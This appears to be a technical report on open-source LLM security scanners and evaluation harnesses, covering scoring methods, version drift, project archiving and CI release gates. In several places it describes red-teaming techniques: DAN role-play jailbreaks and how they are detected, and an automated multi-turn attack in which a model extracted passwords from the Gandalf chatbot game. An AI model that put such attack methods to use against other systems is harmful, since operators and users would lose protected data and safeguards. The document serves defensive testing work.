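# Relying on open-source scanners and evaluation harnesses for language models: maintenance, version drift and use in CI pipelines

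## What scanners and harnesses are made of

Organisations that build products on large language models test them before release and again whenever something changes. Some tests check quality, such as whether the model answers questions correctly, and others check security, such as whether an outsider can persuade the model to leak data or break its rules. Much of this work runs on open-source tools, whose code anyone may download, read and alter. These tools are young, and their owners rewrite them, sell them or stop maintaining them. The models used for part of the testing change too, so a test result can change even when the product has not.

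A *scanner* sends adversarial prompts to a model or application and reports which ones succeeded. A *harness* runs fixed test sets and computes scores. The *target* is what the team is testing, either a model alone or an application with its own instructions, documents and filters. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their scanner to Nmap, which maps a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. OpenAI's *Red teaming* presents adversarial testing as a complement to ordinary evaluation, for kinds of misuse that routine quality tests tend to miss.

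The chip maker NVIDIA maintains garak, a command-line scanner with more than 190 probes, each of which is one attack or one family of attack prompts. Microsoft's PyRIT comes from the team that attacks the company's own AI systems, and combines a scanner with a graphical interface and a Python framework for building custom attacks. Promptfoo is both a scanner and a harness. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the operator defines test cases in a configuration file and Promptfoo runs them against the target. Giskard is similarly divided into a scan, which generates tests from a description of the application, and a library called Checks, for tests that a team writes itself. DeepTeam is a scanner that Confident AI builds on its own evaluation framework, DeepEval. Among the tools that are only harnesses, Inspect comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute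 (AISI) and lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether "DAN" prompts work on its chatbot. These are an old family of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who can "do anything now". The team gives garak the type and name of the target. The program loads the DAN probe and, according to garak's documentation, reads the probe's code to find which scorers belong to it. A *scorer* determines whether a response counts as a failure.

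An adapter then connects the probe to the target. It handles the login, slows down when the service is busy, and passes the prompt on. By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The program logs each try and its responses in a record, which garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls an attempt.

For the DAN probe, the scorer then searches each response for the marker "[DAN]", which a model that has accepted the role tends to print. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* calls a response with the marker a hit and an ordinary refusal a pass. Another component counts hits and passes for each pair of probe and scorer. The *attack success rate* is the number of hits divided by the number of scored responses.

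The last step usually happens outside the scanner, in a *CI pipeline* (continuous integration), a set of automated checks that run whenever code, prompts or models change. The pipeline may contain a *gate*, a rule that blocks a release when a test result crosses a threshold. An example in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* blocks the release if fewer than 95% of the tests pass. The pipeline receives the outcome as an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the code is 100 when a test has failed or the pass rate is too low, and 1 for any other error. A pipeline set up to check for these codes can distinguish a target that performed badly from a test that didn't run properly.

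Other tools work in much the same way but use different names for their parts. Garak's "detector" is called a "scorer" in PyRIT and a "grader" in Promptfoo. In garak's code, a "harness" is only the component that coordinates a run. PyRIT's "target" can be any endpoint that receives a prompt, including the models that write attacks or grade responses.

### Fixed prompts and live attackers

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four scanners and found that all four are built from pairs of an attacker, which supplies prompts, and an evaluator, which judges the responses. The attacker can be a stored list of prompts or a language model that composes them during the run.

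A scanner that uses a stored list sends the same prompts every time, so a team can compare this week's result with last month's. But such an audit is brittle, as Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers only a small part of what an attacker might type. Garak therefore also includes adaptive probes, such as one in which an attacking model converses with the target and adjusts to its replies.

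A live attack typically involves three models: the target, an adversarial model that writes the prompts, and a grader (NVISO, *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, 2026). In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Gandalf, a public game from the security company Lakera in which players coax a password out of a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prompts, tracked the conversation, refined its approach and extracted the passwords for the first four levels.

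In a loop like this, the scorer also affects how long the attack runs. Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, notes that a verdict of "true" immediately ends a multi-turn attack in PyRIT. A false positive therefore cuts the attack short, and a false negative lets it continue, so replacing the scorer changes which prompts the target receives as well as how the tool counts them.

Promptfoo uses both model-written tests and tests from public datasets. Its modules for individual vulnerabilities, called plugins, generate five tests each by default, and Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists GPT-5 as the default model for writing them. Other plugins draw on public datasets such as HarmBench and DoNotAnswer. A team can save the generated prompts and rerun them later, which makes results somewhat more comparable, but it can't save in advance the later turns of a conversation that depend on the target's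 replies. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the installed program requests its initial attacks from a cloud service, so some of the work happens outside the team's own machine.

### Text patterns, classifiers and judges

The choice of scorer matters at least as much as the choice of prompts. Garak has three scorers that look for refusals, and its reference pages document the two that need no general language model. The simplest searches for phrases from ChatGPT's refusals in an old collection of conversations. It reports a hit when it finds none of them, so it counts a refusal in unfamiliar words as compliance. The second is a small classifier that its developers trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples to tell refusals from other responses.

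This second scorer is similar to a *guard model*, a classifier trained to label prompts or responses as unsafe. The third is a *judge model*, a general language model given grading instructions. Garak's default judge is Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, but users can substitute another. The judge can also check whether the response contains harmful content that fulfils the request. If a target replies "Sure" and then offers nothing useful, a scorer that looks for refusals counts a hit, while a judge that looks for harmful content counts a pass.

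PyRIT's developers went through the same progression. Song recalls that early versions looked for a password in the output, or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal, and that this did not scale to more complex attacks. The model judges that followed were more flexible, but they flagged harmless replies that sounded dangerous and passed harmful ones wrapped in polite disclaimers. Microsoft's *true false scorers* notes that they are also slower, since each score requires a model call.

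According to Song, the things that affect a judge's verdicts include its underlying model, its system prompt, the rubric that defines each grade and the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is). PyRIT computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the relevant settings and stores accuracy measurements under it, so that users don't mistake one configuration's results for another's.

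Harnesses, like scanners, can check outputs by matching text or by using a model as a judge. UK AISI's Inspect includes both kinds of scorer, and one of its text-matching scorers checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the output. In lm-evaluation-harness, exact matching has options to ignore case and punctuation (*scoring and metrics*). If punctuation counts, "London." is marked wrong when the stored answer is "London", so one option in a configuration file can change a model's score when its knowledge hasn't changed.

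Runtime filters also use guard models. One such filter, the open-source toolkit LLM Guard, inspects live traffic between users and a model and blocks or cleans what its classifiers flag. It sends no attacks and produces no test score. Scanners and filters still overlap, since a team can use the same classifiers to grade a scanner's results, and DeepTeam offers guardrails alongside its attacks. If a team filters and scores with the same classifier, the scorer is likely to miss the same harmful text as the filter, and the test will make the protection look better than it is.

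### From labels to a number

Even with every label settled, a tool has to decide how to add the labels up. Suppose a jailbreak works on one response in five. Garak's *Reporting* gives two figures for this case. The pooled attack success rate is 20%. But an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, so garak also reports hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* responses to a prompt is a hit. With *n* responses, of which *c* are hits, the standard estimate is

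hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For one hit in five this gives 20% at k = 1, 40% at k = 2 and 100% at k = 5. Garak averages the figure across prompts. All of these numbers describe the same five responses, and a gate that switched from one to another would behave quite differently.

Relative scores also depend on the models used for comparison. Garak compares a target's pass rate with those of a reference group of recent models and reports a Z-score, the distance from the group's average in standard deviations. If the group averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a target that passes 80% of the time scores +1. If the group is replaced with stronger models that average 85% with the same spread, the same target scores −0.5. Garak's *Calibration* acknowledges that the group needs recent models but that frequent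 updates make runs hard to compare.

### Failures that raise an error and failures that do not

An expired key, a deleted dataset or a renamed option raises an error and halts the run until somebody repairs it, so nobody mistakes the failure for a result. Other changes let the run finish but alter its number. *Drift* is a change in results that comes from the tool, its scorer or its data while the target stays the same, and it is most dangerous when it produces no error message.

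A change can also cause an error that leads to a wrong score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four samples in Inspect. The first answer is correct, the second is wrong, the scoring code fails on the third, and the judge returns a verdict on the fourth that the program cannot read. By default, the error on the third sample would abort the run. If the run continues, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two samples. The unreadable verdict would not abort the run. Inspect leaves that sample out of the average as unscored and does not ask the judge again. However, if a text-extraction scorer cannot find the required pattern in the target model's answer, the answer counts as wrong.

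Unreadable verdicts can raise measured accuracy substantially. If half of 100 answers are right, and an updated judge wraps its verdicts on 30 of the wrong ones in a new format that the scorer can't read, accuracy rises from 50% to 71% because only the other 70 answers count. Inspect records how many samples went unscored, so a careful reader could catch this. However, running samples more than once can hide the gap. When a sample runs twice, and one run is scored correct while the other has an unreadable verdict, the default averaging counts the sample as fully correct and does not report the missing verdict.

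Promptfoo's sample gate has a similar flaw. It divides successes by successes plus failures, which leaves out errors because the program counts them separately. With 59 successes, one failure and 40 errors, the result is 98.3%, above the 95% threshold. A pipeline that relies on that formula alone would approve the release even though 40 of its 100 tests ended in errors.

The usual defence is *pinning*, which means fixing the exact version of a package, model or dataset so that it changes only on purpose. Each part has to be pinned separately. *BlackIce* (2025) distributes a collection of red-teaming tools as a Docker image, a bundle of software and everything it needs to run, so all its users get the same environment. But a container does not pin what it downloads after it starts. In Promptfoo's own Docker example, the start command fetches the latest version of the program. Garak keeps large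 files such as models outside its code repository, and the default settings of its refusal classifier name a model on the hosting site Hugging Face without specifying a revision. The classifier could therefore change even if a team keeps garak itself at one version.

| Part | Who controls it | Can a team pin it? | What a change does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool code | The project's maintainers | Yes, by package version or commit | A removed option raises an error; a new default or counting rule silently alters the result |
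| Probes and datasets | The maintainers or outside publishers; for live attacks, also the attacker model's provider | Stored prompts: yes, by revision or local copy. Live conversations: only in part | A missing dataset raises an error; edited, added or newly generated prompts silently alter the result |
| Scorer | Text patterns: the maintainers. Guard models: whoever publishes the weights. Judges: the model's provider and whoever writes the grading prompt | Patterns and downloaded weights: yes. Hosted judges: only while the provider keeps a fixed version available | Usually silent; a withdrawn model raises an error, but unreadable verdicts may simply drop out of the count |
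| Hosted services | The company that runs them | No, beyond any fixed versions it offers | A closure or expired key raises an error; a new model behind an old name silently alters the result |
| Dependencies | Many separate maintainers | Yes, with a list of exact versions or a fixed container image | Often an error at installation or start-up; sometimes a silent change in how the software processes text |

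## How open-source projects end, and what their users can do

Pinning protects a team from changes it hasn't chosen, but it doesn't help when a tool stops receiving fixes. Open-source projects usually end gradually. Releases become rarer, bug reports pile up, and the owner may eventually make the code repository read-only. GitHub, which hosts the code of most of these tools, calls this *archiving*. Anyone can still download an archived project, but it receives no more fixes.

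LLM Guard and Rebuff, both runtime filters, ended this way under the same owner. This matters for testing too, because many targets sit behind such filters and teams can score results with the same classifiers.

### LLM Guard

The start-up Laiyer AI released LLM Guard in August 2023. Protect AI's *Changelog* lists 17 versions by the end of that year. On 31 January 2024 Protect AI, a Seattle company that sells security products for machine learning, announced that it had bought Laiyer and would offer a commercial version of the tool. Protect AI (2024) reported about 13,000 downloads of the library and 2.5 million downloads of its classifiers from Hugging Face in the previous 30 days. Many of the project's users had probably never installed the library and instead loaded its classifiers into their own software.

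Releases slowed under the new owner. The changelog lists seven versions for 2024 (one misdated to January 2023), then none for nine months. On 28 April 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced an agreement to buy Protect AI. The last version of LLM Guard, 0.3.16, followed on 19 May, and the purchase closed on 22 July. Palo Alto Networks said Protect AI's technology and staff would go into Prisma AIRS, its commercial platform. The announcement doesn't mention LLM Guard.

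LLM Guard's repository was last updated on 15 December 2025, according to dev.co's directory entry *llm-guard*. In March 2026, Protect AI's GitHub page still listed LLM Guard among its open-source projects, with no sign that it had closed. The changelog had an empty heading for version 0.3.17. The repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a migration guide from Grepture, which sells a replacement. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* reports that, according to Protect AI's notice, neither the project nor its classifier models on Hugging Face are under active development or maintained.

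Ben calls this the familiar course of open source backed by venture capital, in which a larger company buys the owner, priorities shift and development slows. The dates only partly support that account. Releases had already become rare in the second half of 2024, months before Palo Alto Networks announced its offer, so the second purchase can't have started the decline, though it may well have determined the outcome.

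LLM Guard was still being downloaded often after its releases stopped. Around June 2026, about a year after the last release, pepy.tech's *llm-guard* listed 269,747 downloads over 30 days, about one-eleventh of the 2.98 million since the project began. Automated builds fetch a package again on every run, so there were far fewer users than downloads, but the figure suggests that many pipelines were still installing the tool. In September 2026, two months after the project was archived, *Security & Guardrails*, a guide from the monitoring software company Langfuse, still included instructions to install LLM Guard.

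### Rebuff

Rebuff, an older and smaller project, looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. It combines fixed rules, a judge model, a database of earlier attacks and "canary" words, which it plants in a prompt so that their appearance in the output reveals a leak. The repository dates from April 2023, and Protect AI acquired the project that July. LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, added support for it, and LangChain's *Rebuff* recommended it.

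Rebuff's last version, 0.1.1, came out on 20 January 2024. Its release notes, preserved by SourceForge (2024), describe it as a major release for Python users. Earlier versions sent text to a hosted service, the Rebuff Playground, but the new one ran its checks on the user's own machine. The notes also promised support for local databases and local models. Eleven days later, Protect AI announced the purchase of LLM Guard's maker, and according to Cankurt's *Rebuff*, the company moved its work on prompt injection there.

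The last change to Rebuff's code came on 7 August 2024. On 10 May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source repositories, still recorded the project as open, with 33 unresolved issues. Protect AI archived it six days later. For nine months, users could not tell from the repository's status that work on the code had stopped.

A project can remain in other projects' documentation long after it ends. In 2026, LangChain's documentation still listed Rebuff, with an example in which the user gets a key from the Playground and passes it to the program. Rebuff's January 2024 release had removed that method. A newcomer who follows the page installs the final version with instructions for an earlier one, and will probably get an error. Correcting the code isn't enough, because Rebuff's default judge is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has retired.

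LLM Guard's repository closed less than 14 months after Rebuff's. Both tools depended on the same company's priorities, so users who moved from Rebuff to LLM Guard did little to reduce their risk of another closure.

### PyRIT and Promptfoo

A project can also continue under new owners or at a new address. Microsoft moved PyRIT from the GitHub organisation of its cloud business, Azure, to the company's main one, and left a pointer at the old address. The owner is the same and development continues, so users have little to decide. A pipeline that installs PyRIT by package name doesn't depend on the address. One that fetches the source code from the old address may fail or keep using an outdated copy, and a person who checks only there could conclude that the project is dead. Updating the address is safer than relying on the pointer.

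Promptfoo's case is harder to judge. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying the company. Promptfoo promised that the tool would stay open source and continue to support models from many providers. Its neutrality is a concern because teams use it to compare models from competing companies, including OpenAI.

Bias toward OpenAI's models wouldn't have to be deliberate. Developers might repair the connection to those models first when something breaks, or write better attacks for the models they know best. Open code offers some protection, because outsiders can see if the project drops a provider or changes a scoring rule. It offers less protection against bias in the cloud service that supplies the initial attacks, because the public code doesn't show whether those attacks are equally hard on every target. An OpenAI model also writes tests by default, so OpenAI now supplies much of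 the material used to test its own models and its competitors', though that isn't evidence of bias. A team that is concerned can send one saved set of prompts to every model and have a judge from another company grade the answers.

So far, Promptfoo has remained open source as promised, but only nine months have passed. Protect AI's repository for LLM Guard stayed open for almost a year after Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI, and for nearly two and a half years after Laiyer was sold. A rich owner doesn't guarantee that a testing product will last either. OpenAI decided to close its own hosted Evals platform. If Promptfoo's new owner lost interest, the licence would let others continue from the published code, but they would have to build their own version of the cloud service.

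### What archiving stops and what keeps working

Once a repository is read-only, nobody can add code to it or report new bugs there. Ben argues that this stops a security tool from keeping up with attackers, which is what people depend on it for. A check for leaked passwords and access keys won't recognise the formats that providers introduce next year. Protect AI will do no further training of the classifiers behind LLM Guard's checks for personal data, prompt injection and toxic language.

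An unmaintained scanner would age differently, because it would keep sending the same attacks while developers trained newer models to resist them. Its attack success rate would tend to fall, so the target would seem to be getting safer even if it remained vulnerable to newer attacks.

Ben also warns that no fix will come for security holes in the large libraries that LLM Guard relies on, such as Transformers and PyTorch. The maintainers of those libraries still publish fixes, but there is no new release of LLM Guard that accepts the fixed versions. As the tool ages, its users more often have to choose between a safe version of a library and one that works with LLM Guard.

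An archived project's licence still allows anyone to use, copy and alter the code, and the installation command still works. PyPI, the index from which most Python users install packages, has had its own archive marker since January 2025. The marker means users should expect no more updates or security fixes (PyPI, 2025). It doesn't remove anything, and PyPI has no plans to delete archived packages. According to *PyPI now supports archiving projects* (2025) by Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped to build the feature, installation programs still select an archived package by default. A pipeline can therefore keep installing one indefinitely without an error.

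Since August 2025, according to PyPI, the marker has also appeared in the machine-readable index, so an automated check can look for it before each run. The check can easily miss projects that have ended, because only the owner can mark a project as archived, the marker on PyPI is separate from the one on GitHub, and the index treats a project as "active" unless someone has changed its status. In December 2026, *Rebuff.ai* on PyPI carried no archive notice, more than a year and a half after Protect AI had closed the repository. An "archived" status is therefore good evidence that a project has ended, but an "active" status may only mean that nobody has changed it.

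### Freezing, forking or replacing

Ben advises users of LLM Guard to first list the checks they actually run. The tool has 35, 15 for prompts and 20 for responses, and he finds that most teams use about four. That figure is a vendor's impression and not a survey result, but making the list takes little effort. A team can then freeze the tool (stay on a version that works), fork it (copy the code and maintain the copy), or replace it.

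A classifier that is no longer updated is better suited to scoring tests than to filtering attacks. A team that grades its test results with LLM Guard's injection classifier can compare this month's results with last month's as long as the classifier stays the same, and the end of development removes one source of drift. But when the classifier is used as a filter in front of real users, attackers can try methods that didn't exist when Protect AI trained it in 2024, so it is likely to miss more attacks as time passes.

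LLM Guard is fairly easy to freeze completely. Since version 0.3.10 it has been able to load models from a local folder, and since 0.3.12 its code has specified a fixed revision of each model. PyPI's *LLM Guard* page lists a hash for each file of the final release, so an installer can confirm that it has received the same file as before. The team should also keep its own copies, especially of the models, because PyPI intends to preserve archived packages but a publisher can withdraw a model from Hugging Face.

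A team deciding which version to freeze may have to choose between bug fixes and comparable scores. Version 0.3.16 fixed two checks that had blanked out only the first occurrence of a forbidden text. It also changed how it calculates risk scores, which the changelog marks as a breaking change. A team that upgrades from 0.3.15 just before freezing gets the fixes, but its new scores may not match its old ones.

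A frozen tool also restricts the software used with it. Cankurt lists Python 3.10 to 3.12 as supported, so a team that moves to Python 3.13 has to keep the tool in a separate container with its old libraries. The container limits the damage that a security hole in one of those libraries can do, but doesn't fix the hole.

Forking solves that problem for users who can do the work. Ben recommends a private fork only for organisations that must run security software from source code they control and have people to review it indefinitely. He is right that a fork without a maintainer is no better than the archived original, but his rule is too strict for small repairs. A team that only needs LLM Guard to accept a patched library can change the version requirement, run its tests and keep the modified version.

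Retraining the classifiers takes much more work. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the injection detector as a 184-million-parameter model trained on material from 22 public datasets and on additional attacks its developers wrote. The card names only seven of the datasets and gives just the licences of the rest, so an outsider couldn't rebuild the model from it. But the weights are public under a permissive licence, so anyone with suitable labelled examples can train them further.

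Replacing the tool is the only option that gives a team new detection methods it doesn't have to develop itself. Ben recommends moving the checks out of the application and into a gateway, a separate service through which all traffic to the model passes. Grepture sells such a gateway, so his comparison should be read with some care. His best argument, which applies to any such gateway, is that it covers every request passing through it, while a library inspects text only where a programmer has remembered to call it. His argument about speed is weaker. He compares 100 milliseconds to 5 seconds for LLM Guard's model-based checks with a few milliseconds for a gateway, but the gateway figure is for simple pattern matching, and classifiers would take time to run in a gateway too.

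The sample code in Ben's guide also has a mistake that would make the filter fail without an error. LLM Guard's scanning function returns the cleaned prompt, a set of pass-or-fail results and a set of risk scores, as Cankurt's sample code shows. Ben's code treats the risk scores as a single pass-or-fail flag. Python counts any collection that isn't empty as true, so his code would treat the scores as a pass and never block a prompt. A team that migrates by copying sample code should test the new system with a few prompts that it must block.

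Replacing a scorer also means that new results can't be compared directly with past ones. The usual remedy is a *control set*, a fixed collection of human-labelled responses that the team rescores whenever a tool or scorer changes. By grading this set with both the old and new scorers, the team can see how many verdicts differ and which scorer agrees more often with the human labels.

### Checking a successor package

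When a popular project closes, other people often publish packages that continue or resemble it. Switching to a successor may give a team the benefits of a fork without the work of maintaining one, but the team has to trust a new publisher. LLM Guard has at least one self-described successor, `llm-guardrails-maintained`, and several packages on PyPI have confusingly similar names.

| Package | Publisher | Versions | Connection with LLM Guard |
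|---|---|---|---|
| `llm-guard` | Protect AI | Last release 0.3.16, May 2025 | The original |
| `llm-guardrails-maintained` | An account with no other packages | 0.3.17 and 0.3.18 | Its publisher calls it an actively maintained fork |
| `llm-guardrails` | A contact address at the company Lasso Security | 0.0.1 and 0.1.0, both on 3 April 2025 | None stated |
| `akto-llm-guard` | The company Akto | 0.3.16 and 0.3.17, November and December 2025 | Uses the original's description word for word |

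Users can't rely on version numbers to tell these packages apart. Protect AI reserved 0.3.17 for a release that never came, and two unrelated publishers have since used that number for their own packages. Installation instructions can also be wrong. The PyPI page for the first release of the fork *LLM Guard Rails* gave the command for installing `llm-guard`, which is the original package and lacks the fork's repairs. The page also said the fork would soon be available as `llm-guardrails`, but someone else had already registered that name on PyPI, so anyone who tried to install it would have got a different product. The next release gave the correct name.

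The publisher's identity needs checking first. PyPI lists seven projects, including Rebuff, under the account that published the original. The publisher of *llm-guardrails-maintained* has no other packages there, so users can't judge it by earlier work on the index. That isn't a sign of bad intent, but trusting the publisher blindly is risky because a security filter reads all the text that passes through an application.

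PyPI can also show whether a publisher used Trusted Publishing, which ties an upload to a particular automated build instead of a person's password or key. The fork's publisher didn't use it, but neither did Protect AI for the last releases of LLM Guard and Rebuff, so the fork is no worse than the original in this respect. Without it, users can't confirm from PyPI that the package matches the public source code and would have to compare the two themselves.

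PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* lists the new maintainer's changes in version 0.3.18: repairs for two known vulnerabilities in supporting libraries, support for Python 3.13 and 3.14, several bug fixes, and a new check with ten or more patterns for attacks on agents. Judging by this list, the fork addresses several problems that would remain in a frozen copy. One of the bug fixes concerns the injection check's tokenizer, which divides text into the units that the classifier reads. Such a fix can change verdicts even when the classifier is the same, so a team that uses the check as a scorer should run its control set before switching.

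The list includes no retraining. The installable file is only about 151 kilobytes, far too small to contain the classifiers, which LLM Guard downloads separately. Unless the maintainer has pointed the code to new models, users of the fork get new code that runs the same classifiers, which Protect AI no longer maintains. A team can check by comparing the model names and revisions in the two packages.

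A new copy of a model can also be out of date. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is a compressed version of the injection detector. Its publisher states that it was not retrained, so despite its 2026 date, it has had no training on attacks since 2024. Compression also stores the model's numbers less precisely, which can move a borderline prompt's score across the detection threshold.

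By contrast, Hugging Face's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* was trained further, on a public collection of prompt injections. On 116 test prompts from the same collection, Protect AI's original detector found 22 of the 60 attacks (36.7%) and the retrained one found 49 (81.7%), with one false alarm among the 56 harmless prompts. The gain is large, but the test favours the new model because its training examples came from the same source. The original did much worse here than in Protect AI's own test, which measured a detection rate of 99.7% on 20,000 prompts the company had chosen. According to Protect AI's model card, the original detector handles only English and doesn't detect jailbreaks.

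Results on other data show the price of catching more. The developers combined the retrained model with other detectors and tried the combination on a different set of 1,044 prompts. It found 98.7% of the attacks and had an F1 score of 80.5%. F1 combines recall *R*, the share of attacks found, with precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Solving for *P* gives a precision of about 68%, so nearly one alarm in three was false. As a filter, the combination would block many harmless requests, and as a scorer it would inflate the attack success rate.

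## Changes in the tool's code, test sets and defaults

A maintained tool gets fixes and new tests, but any release can also break a pipeline or change its scores. Most visible breaks come from changes to the tool's interface, meaning the names, options and file formats that a team's code relies on.

### PyRIT's breaking releases

PyRIT's developers marked several changes in version 0.7 as breaking, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*. They generalised the component that connects to OpenAI-style models, reorganised a role-play attack, and changed how the program closes its database. Scripts that used Python's `with` statement to open an attack and clean up after it stopped working. Version 0.8 removed an option from a converter (a component that rewrites or disguises a prompt), and version 0.9 renamed the object that holds the result of a multi-turn attack.

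According to PyRIT's *Releases*, the developers made much larger changes in version 0.10, rewriting large parts of the package. They replaced the "orchestrators" that ran attacks with a new set of components and moved storage from DuckDB to SQLite. They also changed the connection to OpenAI-style models again, so a team that had adapted its connection for 0.7 had to do so a second time. The connection now required a model name, rejected the setting `api_version`, and no longer accepted the longer form of Azure web addresses.

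The developers also promised that from then on they would deprecate features before removing them, announcing each removal while the old feature still worked. According to Microsoft's instructions for PyRIT's maintainers, deprecated code typically stays for two minor versions, so a feature deprecated in 0.11 would normally disappear in 0.13. This only helps teams that install the versions in between and read the warnings. A team that jumps from 0.9 to 1.0 faces all the removals at once. Warnings are also easy to miss in a CI pipeline because they don't normally change the exit code.

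PyRIT 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026. *PyRIT Assess*, an appraisal by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that the release removed the remaining support for older code and renamed core concepts, so that "strategies" became "techniques". The release also changed how PyRIT stores conversations, so a team has to migrate its old results to keep comparing new ones with them. Version 1.1.0 followed on 4 September. In early December, Lopez Munoz and colleagues listed version 1.2.1 on PyPI, with links to guides for the latest development version. A user with an older copy has to select the matching documentation, or the examples may not run.

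Other teams at Microsoft have the same problem. RAMPART, another Microsoft testing tool, depends on PyRIT and accepts only one exact version of it. Microsoft's *Releasing RAMPART* asks maintainers to rerun the full test suite after every PyRIT update because these updates are "a common source of regressions", meaning things that used to work stop working.

### What version numbers promise

PyRIT uses semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, such as 1.2.1. In a stable project, developers raise the first number for breaking changes, the second for new features and the third for bug fixes. Before 1.0.0, anything may change at any time, so the step from 0.9 to 0.10 could break existing code without violating the rules. Under Microsoft's instructions, only bug-fix releases, such as 0.10.1 after 0.10.0, were expected to keep existing code working. Code written for 1.0 should also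 work with 1.1 and 1.2.

Other projects follow the convention more loosely. Version 0.4.5 of lm-evaluation-harness raised only the last number, but its release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces, include a section on backwards incompatibilities. In that version, the developers stopped accepting the key `group` in individual tasks' configuration files. In December 2025 they also reorganised the command line and removed the large libraries Transformers and PyTorch from the basic installation, according to LM Evaluation Harness' *lm-eval 0.4.12*. Pipelines that relied on the basic installation to run a local model then had to install those libraries separately.

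Even when developers strictly keep a promise of compatibility, it covers only whether existing code still runs. A corrected scoring rule can count as a compatible bug fix and still change every score.

### Breaks in a library underneath

A harness can also fail when its own code hasn't changed. The tasks in lm-evaluation-harness load their test data through Datasets, a library from Hugging Face. Many datasets used to come with a loading script, a small Python program that downloaded and arranged the data. Version 4.0 of the library, released in 2025, ended support for these scripts.

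This broke harness runs. A proposed fix on GitHub for Optimum Habana, which runs models on Intel's Gaudi chips, describes one case. The developer used lm-evaluation-harness to run HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With Datasets 4.0.0, the run produced an error about `trust_remote_code`, the option that had allowed loading scripts to run.

Users and maintainers fixed the broken datasets one at a time. In the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, one reply recommends installing a version of the library below 4.0 as a quick workaround. Another thread, *raw_datasets = load_dataset(“conll2003”)*, suggests loading a copy of the dataset that someone has converted to work without a script. In September 2025, a user asked for a converted version of BigPatent, a collection of patents. The reply on Hugging Face links to a proposed update of the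 dataset itself.

Staying on the older library keeps the original data but prevents other updates. A converted copy works with the new library, but it may contain different entries or the same entries in a different order. Order matters because lm-evaluation-harness can take the first few entries of a dataset as examples for the prompt. A team that switches to a copy should compare it with the original before comparing scores, or it may fix the obvious failure but miss a change in the data that affects the scores.

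### A changed mix of tests

Suppose a scanner sends 200 attack prompts and 20 succeed. The attack success rate is 20/200, or 10%. A new release adds 100 prompts that are harder for the target to resist, and 40 of them succeed. The same model now has a rate of

(20 + 40) / (200 + 100) = 60/300 = 20%.

A gate set at 15% would block the release, even though the model responds to the original prompts exactly as before. If a later version dropped the new prompts, the rate would fall back to 10% and the model would seem to have improved. The team can avoid both mistakes by reporting the two groups separately. The 10% on the original prompts is comparable with last month's result, and the 40% on the new ones shows a weakness that the old test did not detect.

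*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a real example of this effect. The study tried eight attack methods on three models and scored the responses in three ways, which gave average success rates of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%. Including the same requests without any attack lowered the averages to 62.1%, 17.9% and 24.7%. Neither set of averages is wrong, but a tool that switched from the first to the second would report a drop of two to six points for unchanged models.

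Bug fixes can also change the mix of prompts. Before version 0.8, one of PyRIT's functions loaded only one category of a dataset even when the user asked for both, so the same line of code supplied more prompts after the fix. Version 0.8 also changed how PyRIT handles prompts that Azure's content filter blocks. Azure reported some of these blocks with error code 500, which normally means a server has failed, and this caused errors in some users' runs. According to Ecosyste.ms, PyRIT now records these blocks as blocked responses. Suppose 20 of 100 scored attacks succeeded and 25 more ended in such errors. If the scorer now counts those 25 as failed attacks, the success rate falls from 20% to 20/125, or 16%.

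### The same model under different settings

Tools also differ in how they format prompts, how long they allow answers to be and how they extract the final answer from a response. Two recent works measured how such choices affect the same model's score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, mostly changed one setting at a time on small open models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and SecEval and RedSage-Bench test cybersecurity knowledge.

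| What changed | Model and test | Scores | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest answer allowed: 8 or 1,024 tokens | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.08% or 93.18% | Verma |
| Longest answer allowed: 5 or 16 tokens | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% or 81.4% | Berriche and colleagues |
| Rule for finding the final number in the same responses | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 54.59% to 90.37% | Verma |
| Exact match or prefix match on the same responses | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% or 80.0% | Berriche and colleagues |
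| Order of the same five examples in the prompt | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 35.8% to 69.8% | Verma |
| Answer taken from generated text or from probabilities | Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 45.7% or 86.6% | Berriche and colleagues |
| Answer taken from generated text or from probabilities | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 85.9% or 59.2% | Berriche and colleagues |

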